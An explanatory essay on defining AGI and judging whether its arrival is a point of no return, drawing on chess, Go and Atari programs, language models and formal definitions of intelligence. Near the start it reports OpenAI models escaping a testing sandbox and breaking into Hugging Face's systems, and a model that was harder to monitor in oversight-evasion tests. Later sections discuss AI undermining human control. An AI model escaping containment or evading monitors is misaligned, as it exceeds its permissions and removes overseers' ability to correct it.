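# How to judge whether artificial general intelligence has arrived, and whether its arrival is a point of no return

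## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly a human's breadth of ability. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which can do only one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. For most of the term's history, people expected or feared AGI in the future, but leading companies now talk about it in the present tense. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

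Checking such a claim requires finding out how many kinds of task the system can do, how well, and compared with whom. Whether people could still undo the consequences is a separate question. The news around Astra concerned both. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models, during testing, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. These facts bear on whether people can control such systems, but hardly at all on how general the systems are.

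The two questions also need different evidence. Generality is a property of the system itself, so once people agree on a definition, testing the system can in principle show whether it qualifies. Reversibility depends on the system's surroundings: how many copies exist, who relies on them, who has the authority to switch them off and whether the order would work. A model's deployment could therefore become irreversible without any change in the model's abilities.

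A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, describes an "uncontrollable AI" that need not be an AGI. Strong hacking skills might be enough to make it practically impossible to shut down or remove from the internet. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the laboratory Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a single median human. If one such system ran in one building and its operators could cut its power, AGI would have arrived, but people could still undo its arrival.

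### Breadth and level

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) shows that the level of intelligence is a second dimension, independent of generality, by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person and can do nothing else. Large language models are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and generate more of it. The first ones were general but weak. They could attempt a recipe, a translation or a few lines of code, but the results were often poor.

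Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, built a grid on these two dimensions. Performance, in their usage, is depth: how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is breadth: the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. (They file the calculator itself under "Non-AI". A narrow system that does count as AI is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". "Virtuoso" stands for skill at the 99th percentile, one level below "Superhuman".)

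How broad a system is depends on the level of performance required, so the same system can be broad by a low standard and narrow by a high one. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were "Competent", meaning at least as good as the median adult who has the skill, at short essays and simple coding. On most other tasks the chatbots were only "Emerging", equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. So language models appear twice in the grid, as "Emerging AGI" and, for the few tasks they did well, as "Competent Narrow AI". Much of the argument over whether AGI has arrived is about what level of performance to require. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because they considered generality the property that counts. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that can write code or do mathematics,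 but not reliably, is not yet good enough for its generality to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Breadth comes in degrees. One practical sign of narrowness, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that people typically have to reprogram a system after a small change in context or specification before it works as well as it did. Goertzel does not expect unlimited generality to be possible with realistic resources. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, arguing that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but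 plan badly. That is a good reason to distrust any single score, but a person can still take on more kinds of problem than a chess program can, and "general" here has only that comparative meaning.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper on military technology. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can do almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether a machine could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

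Hardly anyone adopted the phrase. It arose again a few years later, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a good title. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. His *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. The term "strong AI" already existed, but the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether a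 programmed computer really has a mind. It also implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, the machine that had beaten the world chess champion.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American that the new name, "artificial general intelligence", appealed to researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the name as an insult to everybody else in the field, and she points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance it.

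The book's definition also differs from Gubrud's in requiring that a system be able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when it was created, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, and this difference still matters. Gubrud mentions acquiring knowledge, but he judges a machine by the work it can take over.

### Superintelligence and transformative AI

People often use "AGI" for two related ideas. One is superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence first and give it the problem. Their AGI needs only to match the median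 person on most cognitive tasks, which is a far lower bar. The line is less clear in practice because current models already beat people at many things, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or a soul. Someone who uses the term that way can reject Brockman's claim while agreeing with him about everything Astra does.

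Transformative AI, the other neighbouring term, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky's definition, as reported by AISafety.info, is AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra defines it as software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten if people used it wherever it was profitable. Some definitions of AGI have also shifted towards effects. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists one based on $100 billion in profits and another based on 10% growth in world output.

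An AI's effects may not match its abilities. An AI that automated scientific research might remake the economy while remaining incompetent at much of what people do. A fully general system might change little for years because laws, costs or distrust kept it out of use, so Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to refer to what a system could do, not whether it is deployed. Economic growth figures might also change too late to act on. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that an AI takeover might happen before growth speeds up at all.

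### How a language model learns

Most of the systems in dispute today are language models or are built around one, and "learning" refers to three different processes in them.

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in, and a probability comes out for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result depends on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random, so that at first the output is gibberish. Training sets them. The software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the right token:

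loss = −ln *p*

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The software then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Language models learn grammar and geography without anyone programming in the rules or facts, and Agüera y Arcas starts from this to argue that the models are general. Musser reports him as saying that predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that a system that masters language can gain a much broader capacity. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unimpressed because the models need so much training data. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first.

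Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model generates several answers to a problem, and a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) scores each one. The software then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Because no human needs to have written the right answer beforehand, this training can take a model beyond the examples in its text, most easily where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Machines are also taking over more of the judging. According to Fried, Astra is the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

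A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so from then on it can learn only from its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model told that in an invented language *dolu* means "river" and the ending *-ak* marks the plural can translate *doluak*, even if that word never appeared in its training data. The new vocabulary exists only in that conversation, so it is unavailable in a new one unless the user or surrounding software supplies it again.

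It is unclear whether this ability counts as learning. Morris and colleagues put the word "learn" in quotation marks when they list it among the reasons Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave for calling the models of 2023 general. Part of the difficulty is that the learner could be either the training process or the finished model. Training acquires lasting skill slowly, from vast amounts of data, and then ends. The finished model picks things up in seconds but does not keep them. A person does both with the same brain, so a comparison between human and machine learning has to specify whether it is about training or the finished model.

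### Three meanings of "point of no return"

In ordinary use, a point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer undo a development or change where it leads. Writers on AI use the phrase, and related terms such as "singularity", for at least three things, all of which appear in Gubrud's 1997 paper.

Sometimes the claim is that events become unpredictable. Gubrud describes the "technological singularity", an idea he takes from the writer Vernor Vinge, as a horizon "beyond which it is impossible to see".

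A "point of no return" sometimes means that nobody can withdraw the technology. Gubrud noted that an intelligent machine, unlike a trained person, can be copied "without a 20-year educational process". Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can include everything the system has accumulated in memory, and that its operators can back it up and restore it at will. A recall would have to reach every copy, and people would still know how to build another.

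Sometimes the claim is that people lose the power to steer. Gubrud reports the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control. METR describes a wider range of cases, from AI systems that actively undermine control to people who passively give up oversight, which can happen without a hostile machine. It also matters which people are meant, because a small group might keep the power to steer while everyone else lost it.

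These can occur separately, as nuclear weapons show. Nobody has been able to uninvent them, yet governments did change course. By Gubrud's figures, the world's stockpiles peaked in the mid-1980s at close to 50,000 intact devices, and when he wrote, the United States and Russia had agreed by treaty to further cuts. People were still steering the technology, though not safely, since he also thought the crisis of 1962 had come within a few accidents of catastrophe. Unpredictability can also occur alone. A government that cannot predict what next year's models will do may still be able to forbid anyone to build them.

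Steering can also fail while the future stays easy to predict. Gubrud imagined a military machine so fully automated that a leader could order it into action "without delay or resistance", with no soldiers left who might refuse. Life under the owner of such a machine could be entirely predictable, but only the owner could switch the machine off.

Of the three, loss of steering best fits the phrase "point of no return", because a society that cannot change direction cannot decide to withdraw a technology, while one that is stuck with a technology may still have many choices about its use. Unpredictability fits worst because it makes good decisions harder but still leaves people able to decide. A society could also lose the ability to steer before AGI arrives. Gubrud thought it far easier to set up controls in peacetime than to halt an arms race already under way, and he allowed that if a singularity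 lies ahead, people may have been within its pull "since the beginnings of technology".

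## Why success at games and calculation was not enough

People have often picked one hard task and argued that any machine able to do it must be generally intelligent, because people need general intelligence to do it. They stopped making this argument about arithmetic early, since calculating machines did arithmetic and plainly did nothing else, but they kept making it about chess for much longer.

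### Chess and Deep Blue

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who created one of the first chess programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their reasons were that chess involves no luck, is too complex for either player to understand completely, and had rewarded two centuries of study. They acknowledged that there might be a trick, as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg and just as effective, but they knew of none. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

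Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent and as moody as a person. It might turn down a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It chose its moves by searching ahead. It generated its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, and then scored the position at the end of each line. The score was essentially a weighted sum:

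score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* measured a feature of the position, such as the safety of the king, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that both sides always choose their best move:

value of a position = the largest, over all legal moves, of −(value of the position after the move)

The minus sign is there because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

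A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining about 2.25 trillion positions. According to IBM's slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, Deep Blue's 480 special-purpose chess chips examined an average of 200 million positions per second. At that rate, the search would have taken three hours. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning removes most of the work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then tries another and sees that the opponent's first reply wins a rook. It can reject the second move immediately, because checking the opponent's other replies cannot make that move any better. If the program always tried the best moves first, it would need to examine only about 3 million positions, which would take less than a fiftieth of a second. Deep Blue used the time it saved to search deeper,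 especially along forcing lines.

Almost nothing in Deep Blue was useful outside chess. The chips generated chess moves, the engineers wanted the scoring to include every evaluation term from chess books, and a database held grandmasters' games. Alpha-beta pruning works for other two-player games, but someone has to write a new move generator and scoring formula for each. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed the machine in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996. Davis points out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. He adds that the program "knows astonishingly little about chess". That is a little unfair to the engineers, who had built in a great deal of chess knowledge, but the machine could use that knowledge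 only to rank positions.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. On Davis's account, Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weakness and exploiting it. A year later that was no longer enough to win at chess, but Davis had allowed for this and thought the ability to abstract would still matter everywhere else. In any case, programmers had found the kind of method that Newell, Shaw and Simon had compared to the wheel, one that works very differently from human thinking but is highly effective at chess.

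### Programs that learned their games

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, said that chess programs rely on the limited number of moves available in each position. A typical Go position has about 250 possible moves, and nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead. DeepMind overcame these problems with programs that learned, and its first well-known success was on Atari 2600 video games.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, gave their agent only the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick actions. A neural network estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future score to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, which earned *r* points and led to a new situation *s′*, training moved the estimate towards

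*r* + *γ* × (the largest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) over the next possible actions *a′*)

The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes early points worth more than late ones. This rule gradually spreads credit for points back to the actions that led to them. The researchers ran the same program with the same settings on 49 games, and on 29 of them the agent reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get a long series of actions right before earning any points, the agent scored nothing.

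Each of the 49 games also required a separate training run, starting from random parameters and lasting about 38 days of playing time. The network that learned Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball and paddle, could not play Pong. Kansky, Silver and colleagues showed in *Schema Networks* (2017) how narrow such a skill can be. They trained a later DeepMind algorithm on Breakout, and its score collapsed when they moved the paddle up slightly, a change that a human player would hardly notice.

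AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, started from human play. One network learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions, and another learned to estimate who would win. These estimates let the program search only the promising lines. AlphaZero needed no human games at all. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), it had only the rules and played against itself. For each position a network gave a probability *p*(*a*) to every move and a prediction *v* of the result. A search guided by the network then examined some moves more than others, and π(*a*) is the share of its attention that move *a* received. Training reduced

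(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

where *z* is the game's actual result. (The full formula has a further term that keeps the parameters small.) The network thus learned to predict who would win and to guess straight away which moves the search would prefer, which made the next search better. In chess AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and it beat Stockfish.

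MuZero also had to learn how its games worked. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes how it learned a model good enough to plan with, without being given rules for simulating future moves. During play, it received the legal moves in the current position and the score or result that followed. The same method worked for the three board games and 57 Atari games.

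Game-playing algorithms had become much more general than Deep Blue's. DeepMind could move AlphaZero from chess to shogi without consulting shogi books. But it trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and like Deep Blue, the chess version could not play shogi. People also had to choose each game, write its simulator, define winning and start a new training run. The simulator allowed unlimited practice, and AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that skill gained through so much practice is poor evidence of intelligence.

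Even within one game, a program's skill could have odd gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The attacking program won over 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of its stones and then surround the stones KataGo had used, a danger that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Davis thought Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in much the same way in 1996.

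### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

Hofstadter's 1979 book also includes the idea that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, which he called Tesler's Theorem after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Musser describes a similar pattern, in which the field redrew the boundary between machine and human after chess, Go and chatbots, each time keeping the two apart. If a task stops counting as soon as a machine can do it, no machine could ever qualify, which is why people accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts.

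The sceptics have a good reply. How much a success proves depends on how likely it would have been without generality. In the form of Bayes' rule:

odds of generality after the success = odds before × P(success if general) / P(success if narrow)

In 1958 nobody could describe a narrow machine that would play championship chess. It seemed very unlikely that a machine could win without general intelligence, so a win would have been strong evidence of it. Deep Blue then won as a narrow machine. Another chess champion would therefore have been very weak evidence, so it was correct to drop chess as a test.

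This reply needs separate evidence that the successful machine is narrow. There was plenty for Deep Blue, which could not define checkmate. If a sceptic's only reason for saying that a task did not need intelligence is that a machine did it, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a similar distinction. They accept objections about what a system can do but not about how it is built, and say that if passing a test is not enough, people should amend the test. By that rule, it is legitimate to replace chess with a broader test.

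Hofstadter responded to Deep Blue by asking, "so what?" Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying that the machine's play reveals nothing about how people play chess. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies AI to understand the mind, but a machine could have general intelligence without thinking like a person.

New tests can mislead too. Agüera y Arcas has complained of an "increasingly mad scramble" to devise tests that people pass and AI fails. If critics choose a test because current models fail it, the failure reveals a real gap but is a poor guide to the models' overall breadth. People with an interest in a positive verdict can also change the standard, and Musser notes that the leading AI companies now try to erase the boundary that researchers used to defend. Sceptics also sometimes change their views. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about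 AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an interview in which Hofstadter says that the accelerating progress "has caught me off guard".

### Language as the revealing task

Language seems a much better candidate than chess, because people use it to set and carry out almost every other kind of intellectual work. Agüera y Arcas makes this argument in *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera and MIT Press). He recalls that when his team at Google was building next-word prediction for phone keyboards in the 2010s, researchers regarded the task as "AI complete", meaning that doing it properly would require solving AGI. For example, a model can complete "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is" only if it has the mountain's height and a penny's thickness and can divide one by the other. (The answer is nearly 3.9 million.) Another example describes Jen, who has not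 gone out for days since her dog died, and asks for a completion about what her friends decided to do. Completing it requires guessing what the friends thought she was feeling. Any exam question can be turned into a sentence to complete, so Agüera y Arcas concludes that next-word prediction contains every task a person can do at a keyboard. He admits that it excludes physical tasks such as walking the dog and folding laundry.

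This argument assumes that a model does the task properly, but a real model can predict text well on average and still fail the revealing cases. Suppose that 99 words in 100 are easy, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 but gives the one hard word only 0.01. Its average loss is about 0.73. Raising the hard word's probability to 0.5 would lower the loss only to 0.69. Agüera y Arcas similarly says that even a mediocre model could speed up typing on his phone keyboards because easy words are so common.

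The 2023 essay's stronger argument is that language models were already doing many different things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input that the models could handle, and they emphasize in-context learning. A user could ask for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, and so give the model a task its designers had never thought of. Nobody could give AlphaZero a new task by describing it. The models' ability to take on such tasks is direct evidence of breadth, even if next-word prediction is not a special task. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, was unconvinced and compared the essay to earlier premature claims, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. More recently, four researchers in philosophy, computer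 science and linguistics sided with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in a commentary in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems now exist.

A serious objection to treating language as the key to intelligence comes from neuroscience. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand words, usually after a stroke. Some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to sentences show little or no response during arithmetic, logic and the reading of computer code. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that anything good at language must also be good at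 thinking.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with more severe language impairment tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices, which are puzzles made of visual patterns. One person who reasons well without language is enough to show that reasoning doesn't require it, but the correlation may mean that language helps reasoning or that strokes damage both. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that two abilities can be separate in an adult brain even if they didn't develop separately in childhood.

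Aphasia also provides only half of the evidence the objection needs. It shows that people can reason without language, but the worry about a chatbot is that it produces language without reasoning. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) supply the other half in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, where they argue that either ability can fail while the other survives, a pattern called double dissociation.

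Agüera y Arcas replies that language models, unlike brains, have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this separation in five models, using five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that need reasoning or knowledge. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task by itself. To test a circuit, they gave the model a sentence such as "The keys on the cabinet" and replaced the activity everywhere outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still chose a plural verb, the circuit could do the task by itself.

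The results partly support Agüera y Arcas. Grammar circuits shared few components with reasoning circuits, but they also shared few with one another, so there was no single language area like the one in the brain. But a circuit for one grammar task did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning tasks, which suggests some separation between grammar and reasoning.

Mastering language did not automatically bring every other ability with it. Mahowald and colleagues found that training on more text reliably improved models' grammar but improved their reasoning much less consistently, and that developers had turned to specialised training and external tools to make up the difference. Models now reason far better than the ones in those examples, but Hanna and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement to intensive training after the stage in which models learn to predict the next word.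 Mastering language did make it possible to give a model any task that someone can put into words, and to train it on those tasks or connect it to other software, but people still have to check how well it does each one.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026 general-purpose models began solving famous open problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof from November that fixed the exponent at 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers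 takes about *n*^2.25 steps. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in topology, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026).

These proofs are much better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's win. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for one game, and its scoring formula came from people who already understood good chess. Nobody could have written a comparable formula for an unsolved problem in topology. The proofs also come from distant parts of mathematics. Because the problems were open, no model could have copied the answers from its training data. Most importantly, general-purpose models can do many other things. A champion chess program that could also write software and discuss poetry would have been much closer to what Hofstadter had in mind.

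But most of that evidence lies outside the proofs. Great mathematical skill can be narrow too. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could do nothing except plane geometry. If a similarly specialised program had found the 2026 proofs, they would be just as impressive but would hardly count towards AGI.

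A computer can check a formal mathematical proof as surely as it can recognise checkmate in chess. A model can therefore practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and a team of agents can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail. The results of choosing a medical treatment or running a school cannot be checked as quickly or as certainly, so success in mathematics is only weak evidence that a model can do those jobs well.

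Comparing 10,000 agents with a person is also hard. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they used about a century of running time. The result shows what the whole system could do, but little about how efficiently any one agent worked. The source of the main idea is also unclear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI had adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

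In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Hofstadter had said something similar about Deep Blue, but the understanding here is that of mathematicians, and a model would be no less general if they lacked it. A finished proof doesn't show whether the agents could have learned an unfamiliar subject from as few examples as a student gets, or whether solving one problem made them better at the next, and both questions matter more for judging whether AGI has arrived.

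## Deciding what counts: the ability to learn or the ability to perform

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned many other things the same way. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the same does not follow for a machine, because engineers can give it one skill without giving it the ability to acquire others. Anyone judging whether a system is an AGI therefore has to decide whether to look for the ability to learn or the ability to perform.

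Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligence is the ability to learn or the ability to perform. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists the AI researcher Roger Schank's view that "intelligence means getting better over time" alongside the view that it means "doing well at a broad range of tasks". A beginner that improves quickly could satisfy Schank's definition but not the other, and an expert system that has stopped improving could do the reverse.

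### Turing's child machine and Wang's definition

Alan Turing (1950), a founder of computer science, proposed building a machine that learns because he thought writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He wanted a computer to succeed at the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate about sixty people could write the necessary program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He suggested instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

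Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try an altered version. He compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments would make it less likely. Because these carry very little information, Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language.

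In this plan, learning is only a means of building a machine that can pass the imitation game. The game tests what the finished machine can say, so a program that sixty people had written by hand could have passed it just as well.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) divides "insufficient knowledge and resources" into three conditions: the system has limited memory and processing time, it has to work in real time, and its developers did not specify its tasks before they built it. A program that sorts lists does not meet these conditions, because its programmer knew the task in advance and gave it a complete method.

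Wang does not define intelligence by the problems a system can solve, because someone would then have to decide which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, AI is just another name for using computers. Counting only the problems that people alone can solve would shift the standard each time a machine solved one, as in Tesler's Theorem. Wang adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, even when that works perfectly.

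*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that a system can be intelligent in Wang's sense and still fail, because adaptation refers more to effort than to outcome. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligent animals and human experts. That change seems right for judging AGI. A system that makes the best possible use of very little knowledge may deserve to be called intelligent, but if it can't yet do anything that people can do, hardly anyone would say AGI had arrived.

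### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measured intelligence by success, but across so many situations that only a good learner could do well in most of them. (Shane Legg is the researcher who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.) Their formula is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all computable environments *μ*

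Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the intelligence score. The agent, *π*, is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action, such as a game, a puzzle or an exam. An environment is computable if a computer could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1, so that the sum stays finite.

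"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" gives the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. But the coins may be biased, and a player who keeps count will notice if two heads come up unusually often and switch to guessing two. The paper's formula for intelligence has no separate term for learning, but an agent that does not know which environment it is in has to learn in order to collect much reward.

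*K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^−301. Deep Blue scores very low because it could only play chess, which is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. They also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

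The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights are just one choice among many.

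Legg and Hutter, like Wang, do not equate intelligence with success on a single occasion. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will be saying yes every time. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. Averaging results over many environments makes such luck matter less.

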